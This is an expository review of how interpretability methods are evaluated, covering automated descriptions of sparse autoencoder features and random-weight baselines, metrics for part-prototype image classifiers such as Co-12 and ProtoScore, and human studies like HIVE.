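Simulating every token takes a lot of compute, so later methods use yes-or-no tasks instead. In detection scoring, a language model reads a description and picks out the passages that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. Researchers often report the results as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 1 is a perfect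 ranking.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical recent procedure. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each sparse autoencoder feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated the feature most. A separate copy then read 50 passages that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random ones that did not, and predicted which passages activated the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

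### A description that looks exact and misses most activations

The choice of test passages can decide the score. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 of 100,000 passages, and its 15 strongest passages are all about deadlines for tax returns. The explainer writes "tax deadlines". This fits 120 passages in the whole collection, and the feature is active in 114 of them. Two measures describe the fit:

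- Precision = share of the passages fitting the description in which the feature is active = 114 ÷ 120 = 0.95
- Recall = share of the passages in which the feature is active that fit the description = 114 ÷ 1,000 = 0.11

A reader who checks the description against passages about tax deadlines will find it right 95% of the time. But 886 of the feature's 1,000 activations have nothing to do with tax deadlines. The feature may respond to dates in general, and most strongly to tax deadlines. The description "dates" fits 5,000 passages, and the feature is active in 900 of them.

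The table shows how both descriptions would score on 50 activating and 50 random non-activating passages if the checking model applied each description perfectly.

| Description | Precision | Recall | Test score, activating passages drawn at random | Test score, strongest 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tax deadlines" | 0.95 | 0.11 | 56% | 100% |
| "Dates" | 0.18 | 0.90 | 93% | 98% |

The narrow description scores perfectly if the test uses the strongest passages. If the test draws from all activations, it scores 56%, barely better than guessing.

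The broad description has the opposite problem, low precision, which neither version of the test reveals. In the full collection, the feature is inactive in 82% of the passages that mention dates. But those passages are a small share of all non-activating passages, so only about 2 of the 50 non-activating passages in the test would mention a date, and precision within the test would be 0.96. A test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages exaggerates precision for any rare feature. Anyone using the description to predict when the feature is active needs to know its precision at the feature's natural frequency and its recall over activations of all strengths.

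*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies this stricter standard to the descriptions by Bills and colleagues. It treats each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates.

### Sparse features from networks with random weights

A description can also be accurate without reflecting anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by repeating the whole procedure on models with random weights. They used transformer language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

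They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model whose weights are random but have the same average and spread as the trained weights
- the same, except that it keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- a control in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so that no token has a consistent representation

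Heap and colleagues drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the descriptions and judged them by fuzzing. On the largest model tested, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models. Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers.

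The random networks' features help to explain this. In one random network, a feature at the 20th layer responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer wrongly described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Other features that responded to a single token, such as "papers", got correct descriptions. A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still find a direction for "papers". The description of that feature is accurate, but the feature's meaning comes from the text rather than from training.

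Heap and colleagues measured the difference with the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens. The entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it spreads evenly over eight. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract things, but stayed lower in random models. Random models' features also tended to score worse the more tokens they responded to, whereas some features of trained models responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. These features can't be seen in the average score, although they are the best evidence that training produced something worth describing.

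The description score was also insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. On the model with 1 billion parameters, a tiny autoencoder had description scores similar to those of the standard one, even though it reconstructed the activations much less accurately.

Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't establish that sparse autoencoders have found what trained models learned. They don't claim that the autoencoders fail to find it. They add that a random network performs a simple computation, such as preserving the structure of its input, and that the autoencoders might be describing this correctly. They tested one family of models, one source of training text and one explaining model, and repeated the runs with several random seeds only for the smallest model. The result may also depend on the data. They cite a study of models trained on chess games in which autoencoders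 found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random instead. A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder decides how active each feature is, and the decoder holds the direction that each feature adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the activation:

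rebuilt activation = Σ (activity of feature j × direction of feature j) + constant

They trained three restricted versions. The first has a decoder with fixed random directions, so only the encoder can learn. In the second, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The third has an encoder with fixed random weights, so each feature responds to a random pattern and training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

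The main tests used the 12th layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with 73,728 features per autoencoder. The probing and editing measures come from SAEBench, a benchmark published by Karvonen and colleagues in 2025 and now a common standard. For probing, the researcher finds the feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it and measures how accurately that feature alone classifies them. For editing, the researcher replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reconstructs.

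These are the averages over three runs for an autoencoder called BatchTopK, with about 160 features active at a time:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version with a decoder close to its random initial values had a description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues ran this measure only once.

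They overstate the results when they say that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Their headline figures use whichever handicapped baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline matched full training on all of them. Across three layers of two language models and two types of autoencoder, full training gave significantly better explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 of 30 and better editing in 20 of 30. With only three runs each, the tests may have missed real differences in the remaining comparisons.

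Guessing would score 0.50 in probing, so the random encoder scored 0.14 above chance, compared with 0.22 for the fully trained version. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on editing, because it preserves every other fact but never changes the intended one. The random decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to failure. In the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only between 0.51 and 0.53, so the small gaps there are weak evidence about the value of training.

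The version that did best is also the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a learned direction at right angles to that starting point. The encoder can also learn freely, and because it determines when a feature is active, it is less surprising that the features fit their descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues partly addressed the first concern by raising the required similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to a learned direction from 0.6 to 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The version with a random encoder is a harder test of descriptions. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, though that is still a lot of readable features for untrained patterns.

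One reason is the number of features. If one random feature in 10,000 happened to track a given concept, an autoencoder with 73,728 features would contain about seven that did, and a probing test that picks the best feature would find one of them. Korznikov and colleagues draw the same conclusion about probing scores.

The true directions in real activations are unknown, so the researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Each autoencoder had exactly 3,200 features. All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

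Korznikov and colleagues found a similar pattern on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso whose artificial features are correlated with one another, as real ones probably are. When 100 features could be active at once, BatchTopK explained 89% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true direction and its closest learned match was only 0.49. TopK explained 95% and reached 0.83. However, TopK had no such advantage on real activations, where its handicapped versions came about as close to its fully trained version as they did in the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues therefore suspect that its success on artificial data doesn't carry over to real activations.

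They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict against the method. They recommend training the three handicapped versions alongside any new design, repeating the runs, and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

### What each comparison can rule out

A high score shows that a person or language model can describe a component well enough to recognise the test cases. Whether the description is also evidence about training depends on what the score is compared with.

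| Comparison | What is random | What a clear gap would show |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated units (Bau and colleagues) | The directions chosen within a trained layer | Individual units line up with concepts better than arbitrary mixtures do |
| Random transformer (Heap and colleagues) | The weights of the model | The description depends on what the model learned, not just on the text |
| Random encoder or decoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | Part of the autoencoder | Training that part of the autoencoder helped to find the feature |

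These comparisons don't replace one another, because a feature for the word "papers" could easily beat a random encoder and still appear in a random transformer. Someone who relies on one feature should also compare it with its counterparts in the baseline, since averages over hundreds of features can match while the best features differ.

None of the comparisons tests whether the output depends on the component. A language model could represent "this text is about taxes" clearly in one feature without using that feature to produce its answer. Testing for this dependence requires an intervention, such as the ablation used on prototypes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* includes one for the GPT-4 descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. It treats each description as a claim that the concept influences the output through that neuron,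 and reports little to no such effect, even for the most confident descriptions. Networks may spread a concept over many neurons, so a single neuron might have little effect even if its description were correct. The editing scores on Gemma's 12th layer show that groups of sparse features can change an answer, but an algorithm chose those features by how well they worked, without using their descriptions.

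## Combining measures, and why no standard metric exists

There are many measures for comparing part-prototype networks, and they often give different results about which of two networks is better. Researchers have not agreed on which measures every paper should report. One recent project publishes 22 measures side by side, and another averages nine scores into one.

### How often researchers measure explanations

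*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) covers 606 papers on explainable AI from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced a new explanation method, one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing, and one in five ran a test with users. These figures cover all kinds of explanation and stop shortly after ProtoPNet appeared, so they describe the wider field, not current work on prototypes.

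Elhadri and colleagues report that researchers who study part-prototype networks have no common way to measure explanations. Researchers compare accuracy on the same few benchmarks, but they evaluate explanations with automated proxies, such as the consistency and stability scores. These proxies don't extend well to harder comparisons, such as between the prototypes of two different models. Tests with domain experts on real tasks are rare because they are so expensive.

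### Twelve properties of an explanation

*The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) takes twelve properties from the earlier review, all with names beginning with "Co", and applies them to part-prototype networks.

| Group | Property | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model |
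| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations, including after retraining |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | Whether explanations for different classes differ |
| Content | Covariate complexity | How hard the features in the explanation are to understand |
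| Presentation | Compactness | How large the explanation is |
| Presentation | Composition | How the explanation is laid out |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about certainty |
| User | Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs |
| User | Coherence | How well it agrees with what the user already believes |
| User | Controllability | Whether the user can interact with it or change it |

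Researchers can test the content of an explanation by planting a feature in the images and checking whether the explanation reveals it. Nauta and Seifert cite a study that added a yellow square to images and checked whether the prototypes showed it. The test is informative only if the model uses the planted feature. Another study they cite therefore built images from coloured shapes, only a few of which determined the class, and took the classifier's near-perfect accuracy as evidence that it had learned the right ones.

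The simplest test of presentation is to count the prototypes, both in the whole network and in the explanation of a single image. But fewer prototypes are not always easier to understand. Nauta and Seifert imagine a classifier that detects whether an image contains "a sun or a dog". A single prototype that responds to both would be as compact as possible, but harder to understand than two separate ones.

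For the user group, a researcher can let people switch off prototypes they consider wrong, then measure whether the model's accuracy and its explanations improve.

Coherence is close to plausibility, and correctness is close to faithfulness. The skin-lesion prototype for coloured patches would therefore score badly on coherence even if it scored well on correctness.

The full set of prototypes in a part-prototype network explains a decision completely, because the prototypes that explain the decision are the ones that produced it. Nauta and Seifert therefore treat these networks as complete by design, but Davoodi and colleagues' results for ProtoPool show that the ten prototypes a user sees can be an incomplete explanation.

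### Three networks on 22 measures

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) presents a software library that calculates 22 measures, 13 of them new, for five of the twelve properties: completeness, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity and compactness. The paper applies the library to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, all with a ResNet-50 backbone, and averages the results over four training runs.

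They used four datasets. Two were the familiar sets of bird and car images. The third, NICO, contains ten kinds of animal, and they split it so that the backgrounds differed between training and testing. In the fourth, AWA2, the network has to name an animal's visible attributes, such as stripes, instead of its species.

PIP-Net was the most accurate network on all four datasets. It also had no negative weights, kept its prototypes furthest apart in the image, and changed least when the researchers altered brightness, colour, noise, compression and blur all at once. The last result is partly due to how PIP-Net is trained.

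Other rankings reversed between measures or between datasets. On the bird photographs, ProtoPNet's prototypes overlapped least with the background and ProtoPool's overlapped most, but ProtoPool had the fewest prototypes in total, with 205 compared with 858 for PIP-Net and 2,000 for ProtoPNet. ProtoPool's ratio of negative to positive weights was about twice ProtoPNet's on the birds, but less than a tenth of ProtoPNet's on NICO.

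The number of prototypes active in a single image gave different winners on different datasets:

| Network | Birds | Cars | NICO | AWA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1,348 | 1,198 | 16 | 184 |
| ProtoPool | 168 | 170 | 3 | 88 |
| PIP-Net | 68 | 69 | 71 | 70 |

PIP-Net has the smallest explanations on three datasets and by far the largest on NICO. Its count hardly changes between tasks, which suggests that the count reflects the network's design more than what the task requires.

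The definition of "active" also favours some designs. Schlinge and colleagues count a prototype as active if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity in the image. If ProtoPNet's best match scores 3.0, every prototype above 0.3 counts. Because ProtoPNet's formula uses a logarithm, this includes prototypes whose squared distance is more than 50 times that of the best match. PIP-Net normalises scores across prototypes at each position, which pushes most of them towards zero, so fewer prototypes count as active.

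Another measure of compactness is the share of final-layer weights that are zero. On the birds, this share is about 99.3% in both networks, which leaves roughly 14 prototypes per species in each. ProtoPNet's explanations are therefore either 20 times as large as PIP-Net's or about the same size, depending on the measure.

Results from the test of whether the display captures all the evidence also conflict with earlier work. Schlinge and colleagues added mild random noise outside the highlighted box and found that ProtoPNet's displays held up better than ProtoPool's. But ProtoPNet lost about twice as much similarity as ProtoPool under the deliberate attack by Sacha and colleagues. The two studies used different noise and drew the box differently, so we can't tell which difference reversed the ranking.

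These networks are also weaker than the published ones. On the birds and cars, ProtoPNet and ProtoPool were 5–10% less accurate than in their original papers. PIP-Net was 8% less accurate, which Schlinge and colleagues attribute mainly to giving it a 7 by 7 grid instead of its usual 28 by 28. Using one grid for every network makes the comparison more even, but it means PIP-Net was tested in a version its designers did not recommend.

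Measures with the same name can differ. Huang and colleagues' consistency score checks whether a prototype's best part reaches a threshold, while Schlinge and colleagues' version averages over parts. If that average runs over all 15 annotated parts, it would reward prototypes that cover the whole bird, whereas Huang and colleagues' score rewards those that find one part reliably. A prototype that finds only the beak in every photograph would average 0.07, and a box around the entire bird would average 1.

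### ProtoScore's single total

*From Confusion to Clarity* combines its scores into one number. Its benchmark, ProtoScore, covers seven of the Co-12 properties. It leaves out completeness and composition because they hold by design or don't differ between prototype methods, controllability because current models are static, and context and coherence because measuring them requires human participants. It adds two properties, input completeness and cohesion of latent space. Each score is meant to run from 0 to 1, and the total is their unweighted average.

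ProtoScore mainly targets time series, such as heartbeat recordings, where a prototype represents a whole recording instead of a part. The researchers compared two methods, MAP and MSP, on a dataset of normal and abnormal heartbeats, training five models with each. The table gives each method's averages over its five models.

| Score | What it measures | MAP | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of inputs that get the same predicted class as their prototype | 0.82 | 0.96 |
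| Consistency | How close prototypes are to those of retrained models | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Continuity | Whether inputs keep the same nearest prototype after noise | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Contrastivity | Distance between prototypes | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Covariate complexity | How clearly each prototype belongs to one cluster of data | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Compactness | Number of prototypes | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Confidence | How close inputs are to their nearest prototype | 0.65 | 0.54 |
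| Input completeness | Share of clusters with a prototype near their centre | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Cohesion of latent space | How well separated the clusters are | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| **Total** | Average of the nine scores | **0.66** | **0.59** |

MAP has the higher total score, but only because of its input completeness score. Without that score, both methods average 0.66. MSP scores higher on correctness and consistency, which the researchers call crucial in healthcare. They warn that a total can hide such differences and advise users to read the individual scores.

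ProtoScore also applies to only some prototype models. It assumes that each prototype closely resembles a real example and that the prototypes together represent the whole dataset. These assumptions exclude methods that place prototypes near the boundary between two classes, where they show what separates the classes instead of what is typical of each. The software requires a model with a latent space and a decoder, a network that turns a latent vector back into an input. ProtoPNet has no decoder, so ProtoScore can't be used on it without changes.

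### Why a single total is arbitrary

An average requires weights, and neither the data nor the theory supplies them. Suppose two models have these scores on two measures:

| Model | First measure | Second measure | Total, equal weights | Total, weights of 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.525 |

B ranks higher when the two measures have equal weight, but A ranks higher when the first measure gets more than 60% of the weight, for example when it counts three times as much as the second. A hospital and a research group could reasonably disagree about whether the first measure deserves that much weight, and so choose different models.

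Equal weighting doesn't avoid this decision, because the way each measure is scaled also affects how much it counts. ProtoScore converts M prototypes into a compactness score with this formula:

compactness = exp(−0.08 × (M − 1))

The researchers chose a constant of 0.08 so that ten prototypes would score about 0.5. Four prototypes score 0.79, which is 0.30 higher than the score for ten. If the constant were 0.01, four prototypes would score 0.97 and ten would score 0.91, so the same difference in the number of prototypes would hardly affect the total. ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes would score practically zero with either constant.

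Averaging also lets a strength in one property make up for a failure in another. If the displayed prototypes have no effect on the decision, showing fewer of them would raise the average without making the explanation any better.

A model that is at least as good as the others on every measure wins with any weights. When no model does this, publishing the separate scores lets readers apply their own priorities. They can also set a minimum for each measure and reject any model that falls below it.

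### Why no standard has emerged

Accuracy is easy to standardise because every test photograph comes with the right answer, but there is no such answer for what a prototype means. Nauta and colleagues point out in their review that an explanation that looks unreasonable may come from a faulty explanation method or a faulty model, and you can't tell which by looking at it. Elhadri and colleagues add that nobody has defined how large a visual concept should be. A barb is part of a feather, which is part of a wing, which is part of a bird, and a prototype that looks vague at one level may be precise at another.

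Part annotations substitute for the right answer, but few datasets have them. Schlinge and colleagues could calculate their part and background measures only for the birds, because they had no object outlines or part labels for the other three datasets. Even for the birds, the part labels don't cover colours or textures.

Explanations also take different forms. ProtoPNet adds up weighted similarities, while ProtoTree follows a path through a decision tree and can reach a class because a prototype is absent. PIP-Net has no separate prototype vectors, so Schlinge and colleagues could not calculate distances between its prototypes. A measure that works for every design has to leave out much of what is specific to each.

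Researchers would also optimize for any measure that became standard. In their review, Nauta and colleagues see this as an opportunity and call building such measures into training the most promising direction for the field. Some designs already do something similar. For example, ProtoPFormer, a prototype network based on a vision transformer, keeps its prototypes on the foreground, which directly improves its agreement with object outlines.

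As with PIP-Net's stability, a high score is weaker evidence when the model was trained to improve it. If designers trained the skin-lesion network to keep its prototypes on the lesion, it would score better on background overlap. It might still detect the coloured patches, because the network's features at a position on the lesion can include information from elsewhere in the image. A test that the training did not target, such as removing the patches and rerunning the network, would be needed to find out.

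### What a common scorecard can offer

Despite these problems, a shared set of separate measures is much better than letting each paper choose its own. Running every network with the same code, data and backbone removes differences that have nothing to do with the prototypes. Published code also lets others find mistakes, as when Opłatek and colleagues corrected ProtoPNet's score on FunnyBirds.

A broad set of measures can also test claims that a single measure would miss. Chen and colleagues proposed pruning ProtoPNet after training to remove prototypes that focus on the background. In Schlinge and colleagues' experiments, this pruning removed only about 5% of the bird prototypes and left the overlap with the background almost unchanged.

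Automated scores can help narrow down the options before an expensive study with people, and *From Confusion to Clarity* proposes ProtoScore for this purpose. When the researchers added noise to 3% of the examples in one dataset, scores such as correctness and confidence fell by up to 3 percentage points. This is a sensible response to worse data, but it doesn't show that the scores track how well people understand the model.

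Nauta and Seifert don't name a minimum set of measures. The evidence supports at least these five, because each can reveal a failure that the others miss:

1. **Location:** how much a prototype's similarity changes when the pixels outside the displayed box change.
2. **Meaning:** purity or consistency, compared with the score of boxes placed without looking at the image.
3. **Influence:** how often the displayed prototypes alone reproduce the decision, and how often removing them changes it.
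4. **Size:** how many prototypes the explanation contains and how many of them are near copies.
5. **Repeatability:** how much the first four results vary when the network is retrained.

Neither scorecard measures how much a prototype influences the decision. None of Schlinge and colleagues' 22 measures or ProtoScore's nine involves removing individual prototypes to see whether the decision changes. A network could therefore do well on both while showing users prototypes that its decisions don't depend on.

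All five measurements can be automated, so they don't test how readers use the explanations. Nauta and Seifert report that automated scores based on annotations have correlated poorly with how participants behave in user studies. A sixth measurement therefore has to come from people who use the explanations.

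## Testing prototypes on people

Researchers have asked people whether a prototype looks sensible, whether it resembles the image region it matched, whether a prediction is right, and which class the network chose. The results depend heavily on the question, so the same type of network can look nearly perfect in one experiment and only somewhat better than guessing in another.

### Judging one prediction at a time

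*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) reports the first studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with human participants. It also tests two methods that explain a prediction with a heatmap over the image: GradCAM, which works on ordinary networks, and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions. The 19 studies had 50 participants each, 950 in total, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks.

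The main tests used photographs of birds and hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations instead of their own knowledge. For ProtoPNet, participants saw a photograph and the prototypes of one species, each beside the region it matched. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, the researchers removed the activation maps, similarity scores and weights and shuffled the prototypes, so that people would judge for themselves how similar each match was.

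In the agreement task, each participant saw ten predictions, five right and five wrong, one at a time, and rated how confident they were that each was correct. The table shows the share of predictions about birds that participants accepted.

| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
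| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

Across all methods, including heatmaps tested on everyday objects, participants found about 60% of explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People accepted ProtoTree's wrong predictions nearly as often as its right ones, so its explanations were almost no help in spotting errors. ProtoPNet's explanations helped more, but people still accepted about half of its errors.

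Some of ProtoPNet's advantage over GradCAM may come from showing photographs of the predicted species, which every prototype display does. When Kim and colleagues added three of these photographs to the heatmaps, the difference between right and wrong predictions rose to 20.0 points for GradCAM and 28.0 for BagNet. Both then did at least as well as ProtoPNet, so matching the parts of the two birds may have helped little beyond showing what the species looks like.

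### Choosing among four predictions

A participant who accepts every prediction in the agreement task scores well on the correct ones. Kim and colleagues therefore used a distinction task as their main test. Participants saw four explanations of the same photograph, each for a different species, and picked the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The average was about 40%, but it covers both prototype and heatmap methods, and images of both birds and everyday objects. On birds that the networks had classified correctly, participants were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, which use prototypes, compared with 71.2% with GradCAM and 45.6% with BagNet, which use heatmaps.

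The prototype versions included only photographs the network had classified correctly, because the explanations were complex. Even with four photographs per person, the ProtoPNet studies took about twice as long as the heatmap studies. For photographs the network had classified wrongly, Kim and colleagues included the true species among the four options, and the success rate fell to 26.4% with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet. ProtoPNet's 54.5% therefore probably overstates how well people would do on a normal mix of right and wrong predictions.

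ProtoTree's version also simplified the explanation. Participants saw the path through the tree up to the last two steps, then decided at each of those steps whether the prototype was present in the photograph. If the two decisions were independent and equally difficult, a success rate of 33.8% means people got each one right only about 58% of the time. The tree itself doesn't seem to have confused them, because they correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree.

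People rated their understanding more highly than these results justify. In ProtoPNet's distinction task, participants gave an average rating of 4.1 after reading the introduction and 3.7 after seeing their scores, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. Across all the studies, people still wanted explanations. They would use a model without them only if its accuracy were 6.2% higher for low-risk tasks and 10.9% higher for high-risk ones.

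### What people and networks find similar

Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the region it matched, from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar). In ProtoPNet's distinction task, they rated the prototypes of the species they chose 2.9 on average, and those of the species they rejected 2.1. So they followed the intended rule of choosing the species whose prototypes look most like the photograph, but were still wrong nearly half the time, probably because they judged similarity differently from the network.

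A direct comparison supports this for ProtoTree, where the correlation between people's ratings and the network's scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues compared people's ratings with the rank of each match. Because rank 1 is the closest match, agreement would produce a negative correlation. The correlation was −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task. Neither was statistically significant, and Kim and colleagues concluded that people and the network disagree.

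The evidence for ProtoPNet is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The reported p-values match a calculation on only ten data points, where a correlation has to reach about 0.63 in either direction to be significant. A value of −0.52 could reflect moderate agreement that the test was too small to confirm.

### Seven methods and three datasets

Davoodi and colleagues ran a broader set of experiments, also on Mechanical Turk. They trained six part-prototype networks on birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals. They also included ACE, which cuts images into segments and clusters them into visual concepts but doesn't classify anything. All the networks used a ResNet-18 backbone. The display showed a contour around the area where the activation map exceeded 70%, instead of a rectangle.

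In one experiment, participants saw two prototypes from different methods and chose the better one, both or neither. In another, they saw two pairs of images, each with a prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph, and chose the pair or pairs that showed similar things. In the last, they guessed which class the network had chosen. SPARROW in the table is a variant of ProtoPNet trained to have more distinct and specific prototypes.

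| Method | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Decisions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.18% | 42.98% | 92.86% |
| ProtoTree | 89.56% | 34.97% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.50% | 40.41% | 96.01% |
| ProtoPool | 61.11% | 31.71% | 48.77% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26% | 35.03% | 89.92% |
| ACE | 53.25% | 30.56% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.79% | 36.74% | 85.40% |

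The instructions made it fairly easy for a prototype to count as acceptable. Participants had to imagine someone pointing to the marked region and saying that the image shows a bird, car or lion because of this part. A neatly marked wing passes this test even if hundreds of species have the same wing. The results therefore show that most of TesNet's and ProtoTree's prototypes mark recognisable parts of the object, but not that those parts help distinguish one species from another.

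The way Davoodi and colleagues recruited people may also have raised agreement. Participants had to answer all seven qualifying questions correctly, and two of every ten pairs in the study were further checks that the researchers had picked by hand. These checks keep out people who click at random, but they also favour people who share the researchers' idea of a good prototype. The paper reports the number of judgments (1,304 pairs in this experiment) but not how many people made them.

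The most damaging result is that, for every method, participants found fewer than half of the matches similar, even though Davoodi and colleagues had chosen the prototypes that mattered most to each classification. These matches came from ordinary photographs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had needed specially designed noise to make a head prototype match a bird's stomach.

Davoodi and colleagues explain that a network needs similarity only to separate the classes. If a photograph of a fox is at distance 5 from the fox prototype and distance 6 from every other prototype, the network classifies it correctly, although the photograph may not look much like any of the prototypes. In one of their tests, a TesNet with only one prototype for each of the seven animal groups was about 88% accurate, but its prototypes barely resembled the regions they matched.

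### Guessing the decision by counting numbers

The high scores in the last experiment seem to contradict HIVE's results. People identified ProtoPNet's choice 96.0% of the time in Davoodi and colleagues' study and 54.5% of the time in HIVE's distinction task. In both cases the right answer was the network's choice, because HIVE used only correctly classified photographs for this task. The studies used different networks, images and numbers of options, and they also showed people different information on the screen.

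Davoodi and colleagues showed participants the ten most activated prototypes in order, each with its match in the photograph, a relative confidence (100% for the best match) and a number for its class. They told participants that the AI chooses based on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are, and asked them to look at the class numbers and guess.

Participants could therefore succeed by tallying the numbers. If seven of the ten prototypes have the number 12, two have 7 and one has 31, the obvious answer is 12, and a person can give it without looking at the pictures. ProtoPool's prototypes belong to several classes, so the display listed three numbers beside each one. This made tallying harder and probably accounts for much of ProtoPool's low score.

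Tallying is a reasonable approximation of what ProtoPNet does, since the network adds up weighted similarities for each class. The experiment shows that people can follow this last step once the network has done the matching, but it provides no evidence that they understand the matches. A control group that saw the numbers and confidences with the pictures hidden would show how much the pictures contribute. If that group also scored about 96%, the pictures would not have helped people predict the decision.

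The scores also cover only favourable cases, in which the top ten prototypes alone reproduced the network's decision, and this excludes most of ProtoPool's decisions on birds. Turbé and colleagues report that the prototypes in a display often account for less than half of the final prediction, and recommend printing that share on every explanation.

### Davoodi and colleagues' criticisms of HIVE

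Davoodi and colleagues argue that HIVE was too small, since it tested only two part-prototype networks, both on a single dataset of birds. They also object to the rectangles, which can include much more than the area that responded. Both criticisms are fair. However, rectangles were part of ProtoPNet's original design, so HIVE's results apply to the explanations that users of that design would have seen.

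Their objection to detailed rating scales matters less. People do interpret "somewhat similar" differently, which makes the similarity ratings less reliable. But the distinction task has no rating scale, since participants choose between four options, one of which is right. In the agreement task, accuracy depends on whether a participant thought the prediction was correct or incorrect.

They also point out that HIVE evaluated prototypes by species, although participants may not have known the differences between 200 species. Participants didn't need this knowledge to compare pictures, which was all the task required, but bird experts might notice details that others miss. Kim and colleagues themselves say that an ideal study would test experts or the people who would use the system.

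The most important criticism is that HIVE departed from the network's own procedure by grouping the prototypes by class and hiding the similarity scores, so nobody could have reproduced ProtoPNet's sum from that display. But when people can see the scores and class numbers, they can get the answer without judging the images. HIVE's version is therefore better for testing whether prototypes look like their matches to a person, while Davoodi and colleagues' version is better for testing whether people can follow the final sum.

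### Comparing people with automatic scores

The table compares Huang and colleagues' consistency score with human judgments for five networks. The consistency column gives the range of scores over five backbones.

| Network | Consistency score | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 65.5% | 40.4% |
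| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 61.1% | 31.7% |
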